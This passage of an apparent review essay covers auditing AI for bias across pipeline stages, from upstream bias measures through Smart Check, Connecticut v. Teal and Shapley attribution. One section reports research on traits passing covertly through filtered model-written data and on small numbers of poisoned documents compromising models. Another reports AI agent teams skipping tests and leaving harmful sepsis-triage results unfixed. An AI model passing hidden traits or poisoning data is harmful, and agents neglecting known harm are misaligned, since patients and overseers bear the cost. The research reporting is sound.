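Differences in what the studies measured explain part of their disagreement. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared distances between words with errors in a finished system, while Sivakumar and colleagues measured the same thing twice. A better upstream measure may also help. *RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026) proposes one based on how likely a model is to continue with a given word compared with a set of alternatives. For 399 words, the measure's estimates of Mistral-7B-Instruct's pleasantness ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ratings the model then wrote. Most of those words had nothing to do with social groups, so this doesn't yet show that the measure predicts discrimination.

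Prediction is also easier when the upstream and downstream measures match. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences before and after prompting, which is closer to repeating a test than to predicting how a model will behave in use. An auditor of a pre-trained language model seldom knows whether it will be used to rank nurses or summarise complaints. The upstream test may even cover the wrong kind of behaviour, since *AgentFairBench* points out that a model can word its answers even-handedly and still act differently towards different groups.

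How a model is adapted also matters. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, while fine-tuning changes them using new data, which may contain the same stereotypes and bring back a bias that was repaired upstream. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a repair survives fine-tuning. They trained three language models to assign more equal probabilities to "women" and "men" when answering questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. They then fine-tuned the original and repaired versions to predict employment, income or credit risk from personal records.

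The table shows the gap between men and women, in percentage points, before and after the upstream repair. The first column shows the gap in the probabilities of the two answers, and the other columns show the gaps in how often the fine-tuned model made a positive prediction.

| Model | Upstream gap | Employment | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 56.0 → 5.9 | 5.1 → 4.5 | 30.8 → 30.3 | 5.0 → 11.8 |
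| Gemma-2 | 61.4 → 9.2 | 4.7 → 3.9 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 10.7 → 7.8 |
| Phi-3 | 41.8 → 2.9 | 7.5 → 7.3 | 34.2 → 33.1 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

With two other fairness measures included, 23 of the 27 downstream results improved. Arzaghi and colleagues reasonably conclude that repairing the model can help. But although the repair removed about nine-tenths of Llama's upstream gap, it reduced the model's 31-point income gap by only half a point. The credit results may have varied so much because the dataset was small.

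Repairing two stages sometimes worked much better than repairing one. When Arzaghi and colleagues used Llama only to turn the employment records into numbers for a simpler classifier, the gap was 8.4 points. Repairing the model reduced it to 7.1, adding copies of the records with the gender reversed reduced it to 8.0, and doing both reduced it to 1.4. An auditor who tested either repair alone would have underestimated how much it helps when combined with the other.

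### Associations that don't affect decisions

Even without fine-tuning, a model may not act on an association. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite family. The models first divided 100 points between possible kinds of school or university for a person with each surname. They then scored applicants with identical qualifications but different surnames for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid.

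Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones. The difference was 62 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash. When making decisions, five models, including Gemini, treated the two groups the same to within a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other three had no consistent preference for elite names. The correlation between the strength of a model's association and its effect on decisions was 0.20, but with so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results are much better evidence that a strong association can exist without a noticeable effect on a decision.

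The applicants' profiles contained plenty of relevant evidence, which may be why the surnames mattered so little. Similarly, Llama relied less on stereotypes when the sentence made the answer clear. A recruiter who asks the ranking tool to compare two nearly empty résumés may get a more biased result than one who supplies full work histories.

An association that has no effect in one test could still affect another use. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for the internal activity that distinguishes self-described experts from self-described beginners. In three small models, a user's stated race or gender changed this activity but had little effect on how complex the model's answers were. The direction of the change varied, and Gemma-2-9B, for instance, had high expertise scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

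The researchers then changed the models' internal activity directly while the models assessed 111 résumés for an IT job. Pushing it towards "beginner" reduced the share of candidates whom Llama-3-8B would hire from 95 to 41 percent. The internal activity can therefore affect hiring decisions, but this artificial push doesn't show that the much smaller differences between demographic groups do. Such a finding gives an auditor reason to test hiring outcomes, but is weak grounds for failing the model.

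### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

The bias studies mostly test whether a visible fault causes harm. A model can also acquire a fault from data that would look fine to an auditor. Cloud and colleagues called this "subliminal learning" in work first released in 2025. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates sequences of numbers, and a filter removes anything that isn't in the right format. A "student" model trained on the rest tends to acquire the same trait.

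In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the step ten times. Each student started as a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and wrote the numbers that the next student trained on. When asked to choose an animal, the first students mentioned owls in 55.6 percent of their answers and the tenth in 21.1 percent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The researchers chose two of their three teachers because an unusually large share of those teachers' output passed the filter, so a typical teacher might have less influence.

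Testing the student's behaviour may not reveal the trait either. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt, the tenth students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the teachers'.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. The teacher and student start with the same weights, and those weights produce both the numbers and the answers about animals. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers can move the student's weights in the same direction that the teacher's weights moved when it acquired the trait, which also changes the student's answers about animals. This fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that the two models had to share a starting point or behave very similarly for the trait to pass. Later researchers have passed traits between different kinds of model by using ordinary text instead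 of numbers.

The trait that emerges in the student may differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. Cleaning the data is also difficult. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) resampled the numbers to remove a visible pattern, but this did not detectably reduce the trait's transfer. Banning certain features from the numbers did reduce it.

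Researchers disagree about how widespread the problem is. Vo and colleagues cite one study in which the effect disappeared when training adjusted all the student's weights, and another that found it reliably only with low-rank training, which uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights. Companies use low-rank training, so the effect could matter in practice, but a dataset written by a model does not necessarily pass on that model's faults.

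An auditor who read the number sequences would have approved them. A better audit would check which model wrote the data, how that model was trained, and whether the student started from the same weights as that model. A stage audit that records where data came from can therefore catch a risk that reading the data would miss.

Deliberate tampering is another reason not to rely on how clean a dataset looks overall. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about the same number of poisoned documents can compromise a model even as models and their training datasets grow. In a large dataset, those documents can be such a tiny share that a random sample will probably contain none of them.

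### Removing knowledge before training

The clearest evidence that upstream data can determine what a model does later comes from an experiment on dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch with the same design and amount of training, but for some of them filtered out text about biology that could help someone cause harm. The stricter filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list, which was about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase. A gentler version used a classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that were harmless.

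The filtered models had much less knowledge of the removed subject, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about the subject. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after their initial training.

This experiment supports dataset audits more strongly than the bias studies do, possibly because of the data used in later stages. Biographies and income records contain gender stereotypes, so training on them can restore a bias removed upstream, whereas ordinary fine-tuning data are unlikely to contain specialised biology. If this explanation is right, upstream audits predict harm best when later stages add little of the same kind of material.

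Models trained on the filtered data could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. An auditor who confirmed that the training data contained none of this material could say something useful about the model but could not certify a product that searches the web. The test questions also measured knowledge related to the danger, rather than anyone's ability to cause harm.

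### Rights and legality

Supporters of dataset audits can reply that the audits have purposes besides predicting harm. Illegal images and wrongly collected private records are faults in themselves, whatever a model later does with them. Similarly, Steed and colleagues say that stereotypes in a model are harmful even before anyone applies it to a task.

This is a good reason to check datasets for consent, privacy and illegal material, even if upstream measures had no correlation with downstream harm. It doesn't justify using a WEAT score to certify a hiring tool. Whether the vendor of the ranking tool collected its résumés lawfully doesn't determine whether the tool underrates women. Auditors should state which of these two questions they examined, because readers could easily mistake a finding about lawful data for one about fair decisions.

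### An experiment that would settle it

To find out when upstream faults predict harm, researchers would need many models with known faults, and would have to follow each one into several uses. The number of models needed to detect a correlation *r* is roughly

*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(*r*)]² + 3,

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent and the other numbers set the same significance and power as in the earlier formula for selection rates. A correlation of 0.5 requires about 29 models, and one of 0.3 about 85. With eight models, as in the surname study, researchers can reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.85 or more.

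Researchers could take several different pre-trained models and give copies of each a gender bias of randomly chosen strength. Random assignment would separate the effect of the bias from other differences between models. They would then adapt every copy by prompting, low-rank training and full fine-tuning, for uses such as ranking résumés, summarising references and answering applicants' questions. Some fine-tuning datasets should contain the same bias and others should not, to test how much the later data overwrite the original bias.

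Researchers should use the same measure before and after, such as how many points a candidate loses when only the name changes. They should report both the correlation and how much each upstream point adds downstream, since even a perfectly reliable link matters little in practice if 50 points upstream produce half a point downstream. AuditBench's 56 models with planted behaviours suggest that building such a collection is feasible.

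The bias studies so far have tested "downstream" effects only in the adapted model and have not measured harm to people, such as losing a job. The last step would be to show the model's scores to real recruiters and record whom they invite, using invented applicants so that no real person loses an interview.

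## Do sound stages add up to a sound system?

Suppose 2,000 men and 2,000 women apply through the ranking tool, and 800 of the men and 680 of the women score above the threshold. The impact ratio is 0.85. Recruiters then invite 400 of those men (50 percent) and 289 of those women (42.5 percent) to interview, so the ratio at this step is also 0.85. Both steps pass the four-fifths rule. But 20 percent of the men who applied and only 14.5 percent of the women got an interview, so the ratio for the whole process is 0.72, which fails the rule.

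The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at each step, so two steps at 0.85 give 0.72. To reach 0.80 overall, two equally good steps would each need a ratio of about 0.89, and five would each need about 0.96. An auditor who has the ratio for every step can calculate the overall ratio from those ratios alone. It is a mistake to apply a standard meant for the whole process to each step separately.

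Multiplying the steps' ratios works only if the auditor measures each step on the people who reach it, but a vendor may test a component by itself. Imagine two tests that each pass half the qualified men and half the qualified women when everyone takes them. Among men, both tests pass the same people, so half of the qualified men pass both. Among women, the results of the two tests are unrelated, so only a quarter pass both. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 1.00 for each test but 0.50 for the two together. *From Models to Systems* (2024) credits Bower and colleagues with an early demonstration that models that are fair separately can be unfair in sequence. Their standard was equal opportunity, which requires that qualified people in every group have the same chance of selection.

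An auditor could catch this by giving the second test only to people who passed the first. All the men in that group would pass, but only half the women would. This check can still miss a different problem.

### Similar people in different teams

Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, consider a company that hires a team and later promotes some of its members. Their standard is individual fairness, which requires a decision to treat similar people similarly. A distance, *D*(*u*, *v*), measures how much two people, *u* and *v*, differ for the purpose of the decision, from 0 for equally suitable people to 1. A decision is individually fair if no two people's chances differ by more than the distance between them.

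Hiring the team is a problem of cohort selection, which means choosing a group, *C*, of a fixed size. The choice is fair if, for any two candidates,

|chance of choosing *u* − chance of choosing *v*| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*).

The company later gives each member a score, *f*(*C*, *u*), which can stand for a chance of promotion. The scores are fair within the cohort if, for any two members of the same team,

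|*f*(*C*, *u*) − *f*(*C*, *v*)| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*).

Neither condition limits how differently the company scores similar people in different teams. In a simple version of Dwork and colleagues' counterexample, a company divides 100 candidates into 20 teams of five and hires one team at random. It promotes everyone if it hires team 7 and no one if it hires any other team. Alice is in team 7, and Bob, equally qualified, is in team 8. Both have a 5 percent chance of getting a job, and the company treats all members of a team the same. Yet only Alice would be promoted if hired. Fairness within the cohort does not rule this out, because Alice and Bob are never in the same team.

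Dwork and colleagues also describe a more realistic case, in which a company expects to promote one person from each team and favours the best qualified as far as fairness within the team allows.

| Team 1 | Qualification | Chance of promotion | Team 2 | Qualification | Chance of promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | 35% | Frank | 0.8 | 57% |
| Eve | 0.8 | 35% | George | 0.6 | 36% |
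| Bob | 0.7 | 25% | Julia | 0.3 | 7% |
| Charlie | 0.5 | 5% | Ivan | 0.2 | 0% |
| Dan | 0.2 | 0% | Harriet | 0.1 | 0% |

Alice and Frank are equally qualified, but Alice has stronger colleagues. George even has a better chance than Bob, who is better qualified.

A company can cause this with good intentions. If it puts its most talented minority employees in one team so that they can support each other, those employees have to compete with each other for promotion. Spreading them out solves that problem but creates another if the company pays everyone in a team the same bonus, based on the team's average performance. A company could also cause this on purpose, by always pairing minority employees with slightly better-qualified colleagues from the majority. An auditor who only compared the average quality of the teams could miss this.

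The ranking tool could have the same problem. If a recruiter invites the best two applicants from each page of twenty, an applicant's chances depend on who else is on the page.

### Testing only the finished pipeline

Comparing the final outcomes of similar people would expose the difference between Alice and Frank, but Dwork and colleagues consider this test inadequate by itself. It gives the designers of each stage no explicit guidance on what to change. It also covers only one fixed pipeline, so the company would have to evaluate everything again if it adopted a new bonus policy. Employers change pay policies often, and the managers who set pay may not even know that software screened the résumés.

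The test can also miss unfairness that is specific to pipelines. Suppose Alice and Bob differ slightly, with a distance of 0.1, and each has a 10 percent chance of being hired. If hired, Alice is certain to be promoted and Bob has no chance. Before hiring, their chances of promotion are therefore 10 percent and zero, a gap that the standard allows. An auditor would see how differently the company treats them only by looking just at people who were hired. Averaging across teams can also hide differences. Two equally qualified employees could both average a 70 percent chance of promotion, even if one has that chance in every team and the other is certain of promotion in some teams and has no chance in others.

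Dwork and colleagues propose making the first stage *robust*, so that the pipeline stays fair with any later stage from a stated family. The people who design the hiring step need only a limit on how differently any permitted promotion policy could treat similar people in different teams, not the exact policy. They then give similar candidates similar chances of joining each kind of team.

For example, suppose every permitted policy would treat Bob much as it treats Alice if he took her place in the same team. The company can give each candidate a weight, with similar weights for similar candidates, and toss a coin biased by that weight. If enough candidates win the toss, the company picks the team from them at random, and otherwise it starts again. Under mild conditions, this makes the pipeline fair under every permitted policy.

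For some families of policies, no robust first stage exists. The method also needs an agreed measure of similarity, and people who disagree about who deserves a job will also disagree about that measure. The paper consists of proofs and invented examples, so it doesn't show how well the remedy would work in a real company. Still, it suggests that an auditor who approves a hiring step should name the later policies the approval covers.

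### A recommender in which repairs added up

A proof that composition can fail doesn't show how often it does. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) investigated this at Google. Its example is a bookshop that ranks books by multiplying each one's predicted chance of a click by its predicted rating. One book by a white author has a click score of 0.2 and a rating of 0.3, and another has 0.3 and 0.2. Two books by non-white authors have 0.1 and 0.4, and 0.4 and 0.1. Ranking by either score alone puts one of the non-white authors' books first and the other last. The products are 0.06 for both white authors' books and 0.04 for the other two, so the combined ranking puts both white authors' books first.

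They then examined a large recommender system in commercial use. It had three main models, one to predict clicks and two to predict users' satisfaction. The researchers took pairs of items from two groups and counted how often the system ranked the item a user clicked above the one the user didn't. It did so 74 percent of the time when the clicked item came from one group and 59 percent when it came from the other, a gap of about 15 points. In simulations, repairing any one model left a gap of 7 to 13 points, and repairing all three separately left about 2 points. When they retrained the models, repairing all three reduced the gap to 1.3 points.

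Repairs worked less well on artificial data in which, as in the example of the two tests, the relationship between the components differed between the groups. The two components' scores moved in opposite directions for one group but were unrelated for the other. Repairing both components reduced the gap between the groups' prominence in the ranking from 0.54 to 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. A different repair method left a gap of 0.39 when applied to both components, but 0.15 when applied only to the second.

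In the commercial system, most components' scores were correlated, which probably explains the better result. All three models also predicted how users would respond to an item. A hiring process that combines a language model, a threshold and a recruiter may not produce as good a result.

Researchers still disagree about what to do. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that auditors must analyse a system of people and software "as a whole, not by pieces". *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that correcting one component can be enough. In systems that find documents, reorder them and write an answer from them, it improves fairness by changing only the reordering step. The two recommendations are compatible, because a developer can repair one component and then test the whole system.

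### Connecticut v. Teal

A good overall result can also hide an unsound step, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut state agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep those jobs, they had to pass a written exam, and all four failed. They sued, arguing that the exam disproportionately excluded Black candidates and had nothing to do with the job.

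| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, of those who passed | 11 (42%) | 35 (17%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, of all who took the exam | 22.9% | 13.5% | 1.70 |

More than a year after the employees sued, and about a month before the trial, the state chose whom to promote. It considered past performance, supervisors' recommendations and seniority, and then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme. The state argued that the overall result, or "bottom line", was a complete defence.

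The court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote that the law protects the opportunities of "any individual", so an employer can't justify excluding some Black employees by treating others well. A fair bottom line neither prevented the employees from making an initial case nor gave the state a defence. The state could still win by showing that the exam measured skills the job required.

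Justice Powell argued in dissent that because the employees had used group figures to show that the exam was discriminatory, the state should be free to answer with group figures for the whole process. He also pointed out that an employer could avoid the ruling by merging the exam results with other factors into a single decision, because then only the overall figures would count. If Connecticut had done that, it could have promoted far fewer Black candidates without liability.

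The majority was interpreting the law as it stood in 1982, but the case is still a good argument against auditing only outcomes. An end-to-end auditor would have reported a ratio that favoured Black candidates. Yet about 12 more of them would have passed the exam at the white candidates' rate, and promoting 11 others did not help those 12.

Powell's objection matters for software because the employer decides what counts as a step. If the ranking tool rejects everyone below 70, an auditor can examine that threshold separately. If a recruiter considers the score alongside everything else, there may be no separate step to examine.

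### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Few organisations have tested each stage as carefully as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how journalists analysed it with the city's help. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, find real problems in a higher share of them, and reduce bias below that of its caseworkers. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so being wrongly flagged can be distressing even for applicants who get the money.

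The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 features and flagged it if the score was above 0.56. The features included an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender or nationality. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the real population. The city also admitted that its staff's labels were open to subjective interpretation.

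The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city chose to judge fairness by the percentage of all the people in each group who were wrongly flagged.

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants (the city's standard) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
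| Wrongly flagged, of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's standard, the model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly investigated women and Dutch nationals.

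To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among cases labelled worthy of investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among the remaining cases, it did the reverse. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The city did not try to correct other biases, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people grew.

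In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on almost 1,600 new applications. Lighthouse reports that the pilot ran from June to August, while the city's register lists April to July. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a real problem than before. In November the city ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions it had also found to be biased.

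### Which test found what

The training data alone revealed two faults, the subjective labels and the excess of suspicious cases. The trial on past applications exposed the bias against migrants, and the city reduced it before the model affected anyone. But the corrected model then passed the same kind of test, and only the live pilot revealed the new bias and the extra investigations. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was also more likely to flag parents wrongly. The city later told the journalists it had never checked for this.

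*Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, still gives the results from before the pilot. It lists the model as out of use, but also says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff can. The entry last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the city ended the project.

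It isn't clear why the bias changed direction. The correction may have been too strong for the 2023 applicants, or those applicants may have differed from the earlier ones. Investigators may also have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences. Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low. A low threshold would explain the extra investigations, and the city could easily have fixed it, but it explains less well why Dutch applicants fared worse.

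Some of the difference could even be due to chance. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were men, and the model wrongly flagged 14 percent of them and 17 percent of the women. The women's rate would be roughly 22 percent higher, but a gap at least that large would occur about 9 percent of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. These rates are invented, but they show that a pilot of this size can easily give a misleading result.

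An auditor could learn more by running the original and corrected models on the pilot's applications. If only the corrected model was harder on Dutch applicants, the correction would be the likely cause. Someone would also have to investigate the applications that only the original model flagged.

Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals for eight groupings, such as gender or Dutch citizenship. Lighthouse had to trust these figures, although it saw no sign that anyone had altered them and they largely agreed with internal reports. The city couldn't reproduce its split of the data into training and test sets. Its new figures for the corrected model also differed from its published ones by more than rounding could explain.

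Equal error rates for each gender and each nationality group can hide a bias against a combination of the two. If a model wrongly flags 10 of 100 Dutch men, 20 of 100 Dutch women, 20 of 100 migrant men and 10 of 100 migrant women, the total is 30 out of 200 for men, women, Dutch people and migrants alike. Yet Dutch women and migrant men are twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as the others. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned before the pilot that correcting for nationality could leave migrant women worse off, according to the Pulitzer Center. Separate totals for gender and nationality can't show whether he was right.

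### Safety as a property of the whole

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and rules that control it. A system can fail even when every component works as its designers intended. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Engineers knew the lander's legs could produce a brief false signal as they unfolded, and this probably happened. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has applied Leveson's ideas to AI.

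From this point of view, the model was only one part of Smart Check. The investigators' powers, the city's monitoring and an official's power to end the pilot also mattered. Those controls worked, since the city stopped the pilot before the model became permanent.

An experiment with AI agents supports the argument. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases, and a cost limit that made the goal impossible to meet. Each model worked either alone or as a team of nine copies, with one manager and eight programmers who each wrote a module.

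The teams' software caught fewer cases than software the same model wrote alone. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points lower for two other models, and at most 5 points lower for the remaining two. Having agents review each module didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the finished system and free to change any part of it.

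Agents in teams were less likely to run the assembled software on real data, and less likely to fix harmful results when they saw them. Across the models, single agents had a 24-point advantage over teams. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the advantage fell to 4 points. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in a second task, recommending news articles. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points. The researchers chose both tasks because earlier work had found a gap between teams and single agents, so the results can't show how common such gaps are.

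Stage audits are still needed even if the system-safety argument is right. In Google's recommender, repairing the components separately fixed most of the problem, and the exam in *Teal* would have been objectionable whatever happened later. Leveson herself derives the requirements for each component from the dangers of the whole system, and someone then has to check that the components meet them. The argument also doesn't define where a system ends. An audit of Smart Check could reasonably include the caseworkers it was meant to replace, or the national welfare rules they enforce. Auditors have to choose a boundary before they start, and a company under audit will usually prefer a narrow one.

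### How often composition fails

These cases can't show how often sound stages produce an unsound system, because most of them became known or were chosen by researchers for what they illustrate. A regulator could estimate this by taking a random sample of hiring processes in which every component had passed its own test. If 10 out of 100 failed as a whole, the true share would probably be between 5 and 18 percent. The regulator should also sample processes in which a component had failed, to estimate how often the whole process passes anyway.

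Employers would need to report how many people from each group entered and passed each step. Auditors could then compare each vendor's test results with what happened to the people who actually reached that vendor's step. Multiplying the ratios from the real process would give auditors no new information, since the product always equals the overall ratio.

Those counts wouldn't reveal the problem of similar people in different teams. To look for it, an employer could add the same invented application to several strong and weak batches of real ones and record how often recruiters choose it for interview.

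## Can a harm be traced back to one stage?

An auditor may find that a hiring process treats women worse than men and still not know which stage to fix. Attribution means working out how much of a harm comes from each stage, or from a choice made there. The most direct method is to replace one stage with a better version, keep the others the same and measure the harm again, as in the paired tests of deployment layers.

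### Swapping one stage at a time

Suppose the ranking tool rejects 30 percent of qualified women and 18 percent of qualified men, an error gap of 12 percentage points. The vendor prepares a better training dataset and a better threshold, and tests every combination of old and new.

| Training data | Threshold | Error gap |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 12 points |
| New | Old | 7 points |
| Old | New | 8 points |
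| New | New | 1 point |

If the vendor changes the data first, that change removes 5 points and changing the threshold then removes 6. If it changes the threshold first, that change removes 4 points and changing the data then removes 7. The share attributed to each change depends on the order because together they remove 11 points, more than the 9 their separate effects add up to. More testing can't show which order is correct, since both describe the same four results.

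The usual solution is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each stage's contribution over every order in which the changes could be made. The result is 6 points of the gap for the data and 5 for the threshold. The remaining point comes from something neither change affected.

For *k* stages, let *v*(*S*) be the number of points by which the gap falls when the vendor repairs every stage in the set *S*. The Shapley value of stage *i* is

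*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*k* − |*S*| − 1)! / *k*! ] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over every set *S* of stages that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of stages in *S*. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the stages in *S* come before *i*. With two stages, each of the two orders has a weight of one half.

Each added stage doubles the number of versions to test. Galdon Clavell's eight transitions would require 256 versions, and the vendor would have to retrain many of them several times because training is partly random. Chance also limits how precisely an auditor can compare stages. In the example, the two Shapley values differ by 1 point, the difference between the 8-point and 7-point gaps. If the vendor measured each gap on a separate group of applicants with a margin of error of 3 points, the difference between the gaps would have a margin of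 about 4 points, so the auditor couldn't tell which stage contributed more.

Shapley values are also a poor guide for a vendor that can afford only one repair. In the employment experiment by Arzaghi and colleagues, repairing both the language model and the records worked much better than repairing either one. The Shapley values are about 4 points for the model and 3 for the records, but neither repair alone reduced the gap between men and women by more than 1.3 points. The vendor should instead compare how well each repair worked on its own.

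Finally, replacing a stage reveals its part in a harm only if someone knew how to make a better version. If the new dataset has the same bad label as the old one, the swap will change little, and the data will seem sound.

### Tracing errors to training records

Shapley values can also identify which training records cause a problem. A simpler approach is to delete one record, retrain the model and see what changes. But if the data contains two copies of a false record, deleting either one may change nothing, so both look harmless. Shapley values include each record's effect in smaller subsets of the data that lack the other copy, so both copies get some of the blame.

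*Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2022) extended this method to the steps that prepare data for training. For example, the ranking tool's vendor might combine a table of applicants with a table of client firms, so that one wrong entry about a firm affects hundreds of training examples. Their software, DataScope, tracks which original records went into each example. It replaces the real model with a simple one that classifies each case by its most similar training examples, because a computer can often calculate Shapley values quickly for this kind of model.

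To test DataScope, the researchers took samples of 1,000 records and flipped each label with a probability of one half. They then corrected the labels in the order that DataScope or another method recommended, and measured the model's accuracy as they went. DataScope's order was about as good as that of a standard method that estimates Shapley values by random sampling, and sometimes better. DataScope was also up to 10,000 times faster. In another version of the test, the records came from 100 imaginary suppliers with different error rates, and DataScope ranked the suppliers. The ranking tool's vendor could use this to find client firms with unreliable records.

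Which records look harmful depends on what the auditor measures. In tests on US census data, correcting labels in the order that most improved accuracy could make the model less fair to men or women. Karlaš and colleagues instead ranked the records by their effect on fairness and recalculated the ranking after each correction. This kept the model fair for most of the process while its accuracy improved.

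The method also needs a second set of records with labels that the auditor trusts. If those labels also record who was hired, records from a firm that marks down women could look useful, because they help predict decisions shaped by the same prejudice elsewhere. DataScope would then help the vendor predict those decisions more accurately, even though they are the wrong target.

### Cost instead of illness

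A study of an American health-care tool traced a harm to this kind of choice. Health systems and insurers use such tools to select patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one tool's inputs and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with records of the patients' later health and costs. They also knew what the tool's developers had trained it to predict.

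The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred others above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients were also sicker than White patients with the same score on measures such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

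To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients above the cut-off who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The tool didn't use race as an input, and it predicted medical costs well, as its developers had trained it to do. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including barriers to getting care, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. A tool that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black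 patients were.

The researchers then tested this explanation by training three new models in the same way, changing only the label. None of the three used race as an input. The table describes the patients with the top 3 percent of scores from each model.

| What the model predicted | Black patients, as a share of this group | This group's share of all costs | This group's share of all active chronic illnesses |
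|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to illness nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. The rest of the training procedure stayed the same, so the increase in Black patients is strong evidence that the label caused much of the disparity.

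The researchers could also examine the doctors' enrollment decisions, which corrected little of the tool's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If the doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent, and chance could easily explain that difference. If they had instead chosen the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores, it would have been 26.9 percent.

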